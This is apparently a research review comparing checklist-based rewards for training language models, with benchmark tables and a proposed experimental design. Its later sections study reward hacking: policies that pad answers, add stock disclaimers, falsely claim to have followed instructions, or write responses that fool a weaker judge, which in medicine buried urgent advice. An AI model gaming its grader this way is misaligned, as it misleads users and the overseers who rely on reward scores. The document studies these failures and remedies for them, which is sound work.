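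| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Imitation of the larger model | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Holistic score from the same judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
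| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The IFEval column averages four scores, and the FollowBench column averages the share of responses that meet every constraint at five levels of difficulty. For the four fixed qualities, the paper gives a FollowBench average of 72.6, but the five individual scores average 70.1. Three of them are identical to the holistic judge's, so one row probably contains a copying error. RLCF leads whichever figure is used.

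RLCF was the only method that improved all five scores. Training on the same judge's holistic score lowered all five, and RLCF beat it by 3.4 to 8.0 points. This is strong evidence for the checklist, although RLCF also had the advantages of using programs to check some items and basing its lists on sample responses. Neither advantage explains the whole gap on FollowBench, where RLCF still scored 73.8 without the programs and 72.8 with lists written from the prompt alone.

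The selection of training pairs is harder to rule out. RLCF kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single checklist item, while the reward-model runs kept the 40% with the largest difference in total reward. Two responses can have similar totals but differ sharply on one requirement, and such pairs may be especially useful for teaching a model to follow constraints. The researchers did not test RLCF's filter separately from its scores.

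Skywork, the better of the two reward models here, scored higher than RLCF on both benchmarks of general requests, where a model chooses between the policy's answer and one from a version of GPT-4. It led by 44.8 to 36.2 on AlpacaEval, or 41.5 to 37.1 after a correction for length. On Arena-Hard it led by only half a point, or 1.9 points after a correction for style. RLCF therefore did best only on the three benchmarks that count constraints, and not on these two, which measure overall preference.

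RLCF's gains on FollowBench were largest for constraints on content, such as a request to consider inflation in an answer about interest rates. It raised the score on these from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8. Without the programs, RLCF's content score fell to 55.2 and its format score rose from 64.0 to 68.7. Programs are best at checking format, so one would expect the opposite. Differences of several points on one type of constraint may therefore be noise.

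RLCF was less successful on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It raised IFEval from 38.7 to 46.2 and InFoBench from 74.8 to 80.5, but Arena-Hard fell from 19.6 to 19.4. FollowBench rose from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat reached 55.8. Removing the programs raised RLCF's scores to 55.3 on FollowBench and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Checklist training seems more useful for refining a model that already follows instructions than for teaching a model to follow them.

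### Worse at predicting preferences, better at training

On RewardBench, RLCF's checklist scores did much worse than the reward models. They picked the right response in 71.4% of the safety pairs, against 93.0% for Skywork, and in 88.5% of the reasoning pairs, against 98.1%. On difficult chat pairs they scored 80.7%, behind Skywork's 89.9% but ahead of ArmoRM's 76.8%. There are several possible reasons why a worse predictor trained a better model.

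The researchers wrote the RewardBench checklists without looking at any responses, while the training checklists came from studying how responses of varying quality fail. The benchmark result therefore doesn't measure the scores that trained the model.

RewardBench also measures accuracy on every pair, while DPO trains only on the pairs the filter keeps. Suppose the filter keeps the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps, and a scorer is right on 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, but the policy trains on labels that are 95% correct. Filtering helps the reward models too, so this explains the result only if a large gap on checklist items is a better sign of a real difference than a large gap in a reward model's score.

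One of the researchers' examples suggests that a checklist may help filter out pairs of equally good responses. The prompt asks for a sentence with the word "dense", and both responses are good sentences about a forest. Skywork gives them 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with the checklist gives them 97.3 and 96.6. With Skywork's scores, this pair could easily pass the filter and teach the policy to prefer one wording for no clear reason, whereas the checklist scores would probably exclude it. RewardBench can't penalise a scorer for giving very different scores to two equally good responses, because each of its pairs has a designated winner.

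Accuracy also doesn't show what a scorer's errors have in common. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but errors that all favour the same style will train the policy to adopt that style, even if there are fewer of them.

A simpler explanation for the low safety score is that a checklist for a harmful request tends to list what a helpful answer would contain, so a refusal fails most of the items. None of the five training benchmarks is a safety test, so the results would not show any harm from this. The researchers warn that RLCF is no substitute for safety training.

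### A list as a guide to one mark

*Rubrics as Rewards* tests checklists with GRPO instead of DPO. Gunjal and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. For each prompt, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a list of 7 to 20 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

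The explicit reward is the weighted mean of yes-or-no verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list and gives one mark from 1 to 10.

The implicit version did best overall. Training with it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, compared with training on a single overall mark from a judge that saw only the prompt and the response. HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

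The best reward in this study was therefore a single overall score guided by a checklist. This is stronger evidence for writing the criteria down than for adding up separate verdicts on them. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, though easier to interpret.

A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the checklist from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using the implicit version for every run with a checklist.

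| Judge's guidance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| The reference answer | 31.7 |
| A list written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| A list written from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| A list written by people | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a checklist raised the score by 7.8 points. A checklist written without the reference raised it by practically the same amount. When the reference was available in both cases, turning it into a checklist gained 4.2 points over letting the judge read it directly. This gain is the best estimate here of what the checklist adds, and it is about a third of the 12-point gap between the best checklist and the unaided judge.

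Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The paper reports scores of both 35.9 and 37.2 for what appears to be the same configuration. Given that difference, the lists written by people and the best lists written by a model are about equal. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfall items left it at 37.2, so neither feature clearly helped. Using only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9.

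The researchers also tried four different judges. Lists improved the trained policy's score with all of them, by 4.7 points with the smallest (7 billion parameters) and 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.1 and 0.8 with the two in between. The smallest judge's result fits the idea that weak judges need more guidance, but the gains show no steady trend across the four.

HealthBench grades responses against a list of points to cover, so it favors a policy that has learned to cover such points. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, also gave the rewards in training and graded the HealthBench responses. GPQA-Diamond has neither problem, because its answers are either right or wrong. The gain there is smaller but is better evidence that the model improved.

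Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four-item list for all prompts. Its criteria were that the response contain no factual errors, answer every essential part of the prompt, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. Training on this list worked less well than training on prompt-specific lists, but only the prompt-specific lists contained facts from the reference answers. The shared-list test of Thinking Checklist Reward had a similar confound.

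### When one benchmark decides the average

In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete comparison of rewards. Their system turns documents into questions, each with a reference answer and a checklist averaging about 11 items. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with the same GRPO setup and changed only the reward. Qwen3-32B was the judge in their main setup. They compared the question-specific checklists with a holistic score, a score for similarity to the reference answer, and a general checklist with items such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

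| Benchmark | Holistic score | General list | Question-specific list | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 47.56 | 49.00 | 49.36 | 49.01 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.97 | 86.05 | 86.96 | 85.67 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 33.54 | 34.76 | 34.76 | 29.88 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 62.16 | 61.90 | 63.16 | 61.40 |
| HealthBench | 44.43 | 45.97 | 41.45 | 50.13 |
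| WritingBench | 38.84 | 39.19 | 38.24 | 37.12 |
| IFEval | 34.20 | 45.66 | 54.88 | 10.54 |
| Average | 49.53 | 51.79 | 52.69 | 46.25 |

On the averages, any checklist beats the holistic score, and question-specific items beat general ones. But IFEval varies far more than the other benchmarks. Without it, the averages are:

- 52.08 for the holistic score
- 52.81 for the general list
- 52.32 for the question-specific list
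- 52.20 for the reference answer

The general list is now ahead, and all four rewards are within 0.73 points of one another. The advantage of question-specific items over general ones comes entirely from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints. An item such as "uses exactly three paragraphs" trains a model for that test much more directly than an item about clarity. The reference-answer reward can give a high score to a response that breaks the format the user asked for, if it closely resembles a good answer.

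General items gave the best results on HealthBench and WritingBench, the two open-ended benchmarks. Question-specific lists did worse there than even the holistic score, by 3.0 points on HealthBench. Because HealthBench is itself graded with a list, this result counts against the theory that task-specific lists do best wherever the test uses one. The items probably have to match the test's criteria. Lists drawn from documents may reward facts about a disease, while the physicians' criteria for HealthBench also cover safety and communication, among other things.

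The question-specific list did at least as well as every alternative on the four benchmarks other than IFEval, but its lead over the general list on those four was at most 1.3 points. Leads that small are weak evidence when they come from one small model with no repeated training runs reported.

### A shared list for a narrow task

A shared checklist should do best when every prompt asks for the same kind of work. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one on such a task in *ACTREVIEW*, training an 8-billion-parameter model to find weaknesses in research papers and suggest revisions. They used supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO with three different rewards, and had GPT-5.4 grade the results.

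| Training | Accuracy of diagnoses | Diagnoses overall | Usefulness of suggestions | Suggestions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, shared list | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, holistic score | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, list for each weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The shared list did worse than the holistic score on all four measures, and on three of them it left the model slightly worse than it was without reinforcement learning. Even in a narrow task, a general item can't specify which experiment a particular paper lacks or which section needs the correction. A fixed list may draw the judge's attention away from such details, which it could consider when giving a holistic score.

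The lists for each weakness were based on more material. GPT-5.4 wrote them from a reference by a person, another reference of its own and several of the model's outputs. It then judged the items that needed interpretation. The final grades were for named qualities, not for how many listed requirements a response met, so the test doesn't directly favour a checklist. It may still favour the kind of response GPT-5.4 rates highly, since the same model wrote the lists, gave the rewards and graded the test. Ma and colleagues also had people and a second model evaluate the finished system, and the results broadly agreed with GPT-5.4's. But those evaluations compared the system with other systems, not with the same model trained on other rewards.

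### Better items matter more than separate lists

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, got a much better result from shared lists. Their system revises the checklist after each round of training. Models analyse the policy's responses, look up what happened after earlier revisions, and add, reword, reweight or delete items. The system can keep one list for all the prompts in a field or a separate list for each prompt.

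The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately for science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. These averages cover all seven of their benchmarks:

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 46.3 |
| Holistic score | 51.8 |
| Holistic score, with a reference answer where available | 52.7 |
| Shared list, never revised | 53.1 |
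| List for each prompt, never revised | 53.4 |
| Shared list, revised during training | 54.8 |
| List for each prompt, revised during training | 55.1 |

The best method scores 8.8 points higher than no reinforcement learning, and training on the holistic score alone achieves 5.5 of those points. Adding a shared list that never changes gains 1.3 more, but only 0.4 when the holistic judge can read a reference answer. Writing a separate list for each prompt adds about 0.3 more, and revising the list adds another 1.7.

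Most of the benefit of revision comes from the items it produces. When Wu and colleagues used the final shared list unchanged from the start of a new run, the average was 54.5, close to the 54.8 from revising it throughout. A practitioner could therefore revise a list on a trial run and reuse it. The shared list was also more specific than a generic one such as "accurate, complete and clear". The system wrote it after seeing the policy's responses in that field, and it usually contained more than 20 items.

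Separate lists did better than the revised shared list on six of the seven benchmarks, but the gaps were at most 0.8 points. On WritingBench, the shared list did better, 60.4 to 59.8. When the researchers repeated the evaluation of a trained model five times, the scores typically varied by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Repeating the training as well would presumably add variation, so these results don't show which kind of list is better.

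Three of the seven benchmarks test instruction following, and HealthBench also uses lists, but the gains extend to other benchmarks, unlike in *ARES*. The revised shared list beat the holistic score with a reference answer by 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 4.0 on WritingBench. Results were similar for a second policy, Qwen3-4B, which averaged 59.7 when trained with the holistic score and reference answers, 61.9 with the revised shared list and 62.1 with separate lists.

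In the same study, RLCF's model scores 28.2 on IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, the same as the untrained model. Success on IFEval and FollowBench may not carry over to every test of instruction following.

### A test that counts only right answers

Competition mathematics removes the concern about listed constraints because the test checks only the final answer. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used checklists to teach a small model, Qwen3-4B, using GPT-5.2, a stronger model that provides text but not its internal probabilities.

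For each problem, GPT-5.2 writes four solutions and the small model writes eight. GPT-5.2 compares the two sets and writes a checklist of 4 to 12 items covering what its own solutions do well and the small model's tend to lack. It then judges each of the eight solutions on every item, without seeing which model wrote it. The weighted mean of these verdicts is the solution's reward in GRPO.

| Reward | AIME 2024 |
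|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.17 |
| GPT-5.2's holistic score | 62.50 |
| List written from the problem alone | 60.79 |
| List written from the problem and GPT-5.2's solutions | 61.39 |
| List written from the problem and the small model's solutions | 62.25 |
| Full method | 65.02 |

The researchers call the list written from the problem alone "generic", but each problem still gets its own list. The 4.2-point gap between it and the full method therefore measures the benefit of seeing solutions before writing items, not the benefit of task-specific items over shared ones. Of the four kinds of list, only the one whose writer had seen both sets of solutions did better than a holistic score from the same strong model, and the other three did worse.

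The full method's lead over the holistic score on AIME 2024 is 2.5 points, less than the 3.3 points a model would gain by solving one more of the 30 problems every time. The lead looks more solid because the full method also beat the holistic score on three other mathematics competitions, by 2.1 to 2.9 points, and by smaller margins on GPQA-Diamond, HealthBench and IFEval. But its checklists drew on four solutions by GPT-5.2, while the holistic judge, as described, only scored the response, so some of the benefit may again come from the extra information.

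The number of reference solutions had a large effect. With one solution by GPT-5.2 instead of four, the score fell to 47.08, far below the 62.25 reached with no reference solutions. The researchers attribute this to checklist items that copy one solution's method and penalise other valid methods.

The researchers also argue that checklists put a wider gap between the scores of good and bad solutions than a holistic judge does. In one example, the checklist scores two solutions 0.77 and 0.23, while the holistic judge scores them 0.70 and 0.55. But GRPO's normalisation cancels differences in scale, so if these were the only two solutions in the group, both rewards would produce advantages of +1 and −1. A wider gap helps only if it is large compared with the judge's random errors or changes how a solution ranks against the others in its group.

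### A test plan for practitioners

Gunjal and colleagues came closest to separating the value of the reference answer, the list and the separate verdicts. But their judges never read the reference answer and the list together, so the switch to a list also took away whatever the list had left out of the reference. Five training runs would separate the effects:

| Run | What the judge reads besides the prompt and response | What the judge returns |
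|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | One mark |
| B | The reference material | One mark |
| C | The reference material and the task-specific list | One mark |
| D | The reference material and the task-specific list | A verdict on each item |
| E | The reference material and a shared list | A verdict on each item |

The reference material is whatever the list writer was given, such as a reference answer or sample responses. Comparing B with A measures the value of that material, and comparing C with B measures the value of adding the list. Comparing D with C measures the value of separate verdicts, and comparing E with D shows whether it is worth writing a list for every prompt. The same model should write both kinds of list, using the same sample responses. If a reward model is available, it can be a sixth run, though this also changes the grader.

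DPO makes this practical because every run can use the same responses. The practitioner samples two responses to each of several thousand prompts and has the judge score them in each of the five ways. Each run should also use the same number of judge calls. If a list takes six calls per response, the judge in runs A, B and C should score each response six times, and those scores are averaged. All the runs should train on the same pairs at first, so that only the labels differ. A filter like RLCF's can be tested in a separate experiment.

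The labels are worth comparing before any training. If runs B and D choose the same response in 95% of pairs, their policies can differ only because of the other 5%, and the experiment may not be worth running. People who haven't seen the checklists can then compare the responses in a few hundred of the pairs where the labels disagree. If they agree with the checklist in 110 of 200 pairs, the 95% interval for the true share is about 48% to 62%, which is inconclusive. If they agree in 130 of 200, the interval starts at 58%, and training is a reasonable next step.

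Each run needs at least three repeats with different random seeds. If two seeds of the same run differ by 1.5 points, a 1-point lead for the checklist is weak evidence that it trains a better model. Most of the studies above report a single training run for each reward, and many of their leads are smaller than 2 points.

The trained models should then face several kinds of test:

- Constraints that a program can check, including types that never appeared in the training lists.
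- Questions with a known right answer.
- New open-ended prompts, where people choose between responses from two of the models without seeing any list.
- Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them.

If a model has to grade the responses, it should come from a different family than the judge used in training and the model that wrote the checklists, because some gains disappear under a different judge. The results should also include the average response length, because longer answers often win comparisons.

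For human comparisons, with one per prompt, the 95% interval is roughly ±98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of prompts. That is ±7 points with 200 prompts, ±4 with 600 and ±2 with 2,400. Before training, the practitioner should decide how large a gain would justify the cost and choose an n large enough to detect it.

A practitioner who averages the results should recompute the average with each benchmark left out in turn. If leaving one out changes the winner, as with IFEval in *ARES*, the choice depends on how much the model's users care about what that benchmark measures. A company whose model fills in forms could reasonably choose task-specific lists based on IFEval alone. If C does as well as D, one call with the whole list is enough, and if E does as well as D, nobody needs to write thousands of lists.

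## Finding responses that pass the checklist and are worse

Tests on a finished model can reveal that checklist training made it worse, but catching the problem during training wastes less compute. A bad response can earn a high checklist score for either of two reasons.

A worse response can pass the checklist because the judge makes an error or because the checklist has a gap. In the first case, the judge credits an item that the response doesn't meet. It might accept "sunlight and air work together to make the sky blue" as saying that air scatters blue light more than red. In the second case, an explanation could pass all six sky items and still suggest that the child look straight at the sun, because no item forbids it.

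A better judge would correct the error about scattering but would still pass the advice about the sun. If a better judge gives lower scores with the same checklist, the training judge was making errors. If good judges prefer one response with the checklist and the other without it, the problem is in the checklist or the formula that combines its verdicts.

### Judge errors grow during training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, measures both problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own checklist. They ran the training in each field once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses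 to 300 held-out prompts with the same kind of checklist. The researchers did not use the panel's verdicts in training.

To see what the policy was learning, the researchers looked only at items that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

E = Σ wₖnₖjₖ / Σ wₖnₖ,

where nₖ is 1 if the item is newly credited and jₖ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted items and the panel rejects four, E is 40%.

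| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising to the end of training, but in medicine the panel's score stopped improving at around step 250. HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. With the stronger judge, the scores reached 31.9 and stayed close to that. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much.

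The panel can be wrong too. Measured against the verdicts of medical and science experts, its members and GPT-OSS-120B all scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credit in the strong-judge runs. GPT-4o-mini scored only three to seven points lower than the panel members on ordinary responses, but the gap widened in training because the policy learns to write the responses that the judge gets wrong.

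GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each of 53,447 cases where credit was rejected, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples here are for the sky prompt.

| Judge error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a partly met compound item | 36.0% | The item asks for the cause and a comparison, and the response gives only the cause |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The response says that air affects some colours more than others, and the judge fills in which ones |
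| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The response says that air absorbs red light, and the judge accepts this as scattering |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the different kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore makes fewer errors but still makes every kind. Splitting a requirement into separate items can also help. In 32.9% of all cases, the judge accepted one part of a requirement as if it were the whole, which is harder to do when each part is its own item.

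*MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts with GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The training judge gave some checklist items high scores although the response contained none of the required information, which the paper calls "vacuous credit".

### Correct verdicts on a worse response

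Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model, on 500 prompts. When the panel used the checklists, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without them, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
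| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for the checklist-free comparison probably exaggerated the fall, because judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate response. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Still, all three judges agreed on the direction of every large change, and the instructions alone are unlikely to explain the nearly three-point drop in concision.

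The overall rating also fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

The researchers think this happens because the checklists mostly reward responses for including particular content. They had a model classify 12,956 checklist items by kind, and measured how often the policy satisfied items of each kind before and after training.

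| What the item asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

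The policy improved most on items that require a disclaimer or a mention of a topic, which it can satisfy by adding a stock sentence. It improved much less on items that require specific statements, which take knowledge, and it got worse on items that forbid something.

### Why lists of things to mention favour long answers

Suppose a checklist has 30 items of equal weight, each worth 3.3 points out of 100. If an extra sentence has a one-in-ten chance of meeting some item, it adds 0.33 points on average. Twenty such sentences add 6.7 points, twice what the response loses by leaving out the most important piece of advice. Each extra sentence might also be false or distracting, but very few items check for this.

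The medical policy behaved as this predicts. Its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the items that require content tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the items caused the growth.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changes. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1 points by which paraphrasing changed it. An answer could therefore omit its most important advice, name one more relevant item, and still score well above the original.

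They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists, with three runs per setting and the usual weighted mean. They measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific items, and appropriateness, the score on a separate set of items that physicians had agreed on and that they did not use in training. One of these items is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' items.

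Length is evidently not the main cause of the low appropriateness score. Halving the maximum response length made responses 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. These responses were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from much shorter ones. But another policy, whose judge read the same checklist and gave one overall mark, scored 36.7 with responses of about 10,700 characters.

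Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical items, removed formatting items and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness was then 25.3. With these weights, four ordinary items still outweigh one critical item.

Rewarding each item on a long list separately encourages the policy to add whatever is easiest to add, and longer answers are a symptom of this. A tighter length limit presumably makes the policy drop some of the easy material, but it doesn't increase the reward for putting the key decision first.

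### Rewriting separate items as protocol-level ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which rewards checklist items in groups rather than separately. Before training, a model sorts a prompt's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medical triage, the stages might be ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the group's credit whatever else the response contains. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the group's weight is the sum of its items' weights.

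One prompt came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 checklist items became four: recognising the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). For example, a response fails the first item if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

Grouping requirements so that they earn credit only when all are met changes how much reward an easy-to-add sentence can earn. Suppose a group has five requirements and the policy meets each one half the time, independently. A sentence that meets one of them earns credit only if the other four are also met, which happens about 6% of the time, but it then earns the whole group's weight.

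| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate items, weighted mean | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

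The failure clauses add a little, and strict all-or-nothing verdicts don't seem to matter. One overall mark, given after reading the original list, did just as well as ProRubric. With an 8-billion-parameter policy it did slightly better, 47.6 against 45.8. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results this way. In medicine, most of the benefit comes from not adding up separate verdicts, and rewriting the items is optional. In science, the rewriting seems to matter more. On a different measure of appropriateness, ProRubric gained 7.5 points over separate items, while the alternatives that kept the items closer to their original form gained at most 3.2.

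These results also suggest that incomplete checklists don't explain all of the lost appropriateness, since combining the same items differently recovered a third or more of it. Still, no version came near the untrained model. When judges compared ProRubric's medical answers with the untrained model's without a checklist, they disagreed about which were better.

Ordinary fine-tuning did better in medicine. A model fine-tuned on responses chosen as the best of six by checklist score reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's, but it lost about five points on a medical exam and on GPQA-Diamond. A checklist may be safer for selecting training examples than as a reward that a policy can optimize for hundreds of steps.

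The problem does not appear in every field. On the measure that can be compared across fields, training on separate items lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric also did slightly worse than separate items on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where broad coverage is the goal.

A checklist can still follow the advice to make items atomic, because items can be judged separately without being rewarded separately. Atomic items make the judge's work easier and its mistakes visible, and compound items caused a third of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. A judge could return a verdict on each item, and a program could give credit for a group only when all of its items pass. For the sky prompt, a response might earn T2's weight only if it also passes U2, so that mentioning scattering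 earns nothing in an explanation with false claims.

The ProRubric experiments didn't test this combination, because the judge gave a single verdict even for groups of unrewritten items. Like any all-or-nothing rule, it would also multiply the judge's errors, so groups should be small and contain only items that are worth little without one another.

### Other remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a universal item against padding. RLCF used one to stop the policy from writing overviews. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried an item that requires a response to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This item raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with separate items and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without lowering coverage. Part of the gain comes from overlap, because the item checks nearly the same thing as the physicians' items. The judge also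 applied the item badly, failing 54% of the untrained model's answers, and a stronger model found about half of a sample of those verdicts unwarranted.

Negative items are precise, but someone has to foresee each fault, and there are far more ways to mislead a reader than facts worth including. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a system that writes new negative rules whenever it detects a trick during training. This removes the need to foresee a trick, but only if the system detects it.

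*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the checklist score as recall and adds a measure of precision instead of a list of faults. DeCE takes a similar approach to legal answers. The reward, FORK, is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. To measure precision, a model splits the response into sentences and finds the share that are factually correct and contribute enough to the checklist. Sentences that address the same item share its credit, so repetition earns less.

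When recall and precision are weighted equally, a response with recall 0.80 and precision 0.50 scores 0.62. If padding doubles its length, precision falls to 0.25 and the score drops to 0.39, even if recall rises to 0.85. On medical prompts, a policy trained on ordinary checklist coverage beat the untrained model in only 10.6% of comparisons, while a policy trained with FORK beat it in 68.0%. Ryu and colleagues report that FORK also outperformed universal items, heavier weights on negative items and lists updated during training. FORK requires a good deal more judging, because the judge has to match sentences to items and check every sentence for errors. The judge's verdicts on which sentences were necessary agreed only moderately with those of stronger models.

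Stronger judges make fewer errors but cost more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini, too high for them to grade every training response with it. Tools can be a cheaper way to make a judge harder to fool. Liu and Wang trained one policy with a judge that only reads responses. Afterwards, 56 of the policy's 541 answers on IFEval explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one from the untrained model. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained with Liu and Wang's own judge, which can run code, reached 76.0% and made at most two such claims. A response's claims can't change a word count computed by a program, but the two judges also used different checklists and scoring methods, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

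*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which covers questions about images, extends this to items with a known correct value. A model extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. For items that need judgement, the judge isn't given the image, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit the response for it.

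The researchers tested this with 1,000 deliberately faulty responses. The table shows the share of items the system wrongly credited in two of the four categories.

| Setup | No final answer | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the program | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With the right values visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

On ordinary responses all three setups were about 95% accurate, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the difference. Policies trained with the full method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded for the final answer alone. The method requires reference values and a specially trained judge, and even then nearly a fifth of the credit checks on adversarial responses were incorrect.

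Another approach is to change the checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training starts. *CARE* (2026) argues for updating the list as new tricks emerge, because a list adequate for the original policy may not cover what the policy learns to do later. Wu and colleagues' method already revises its list, and it instructs the reviewing model to look for items that reward wordiness. Revision takes extra model calls, and once the list has changed, a higher reward no longer means that the policy has improved.

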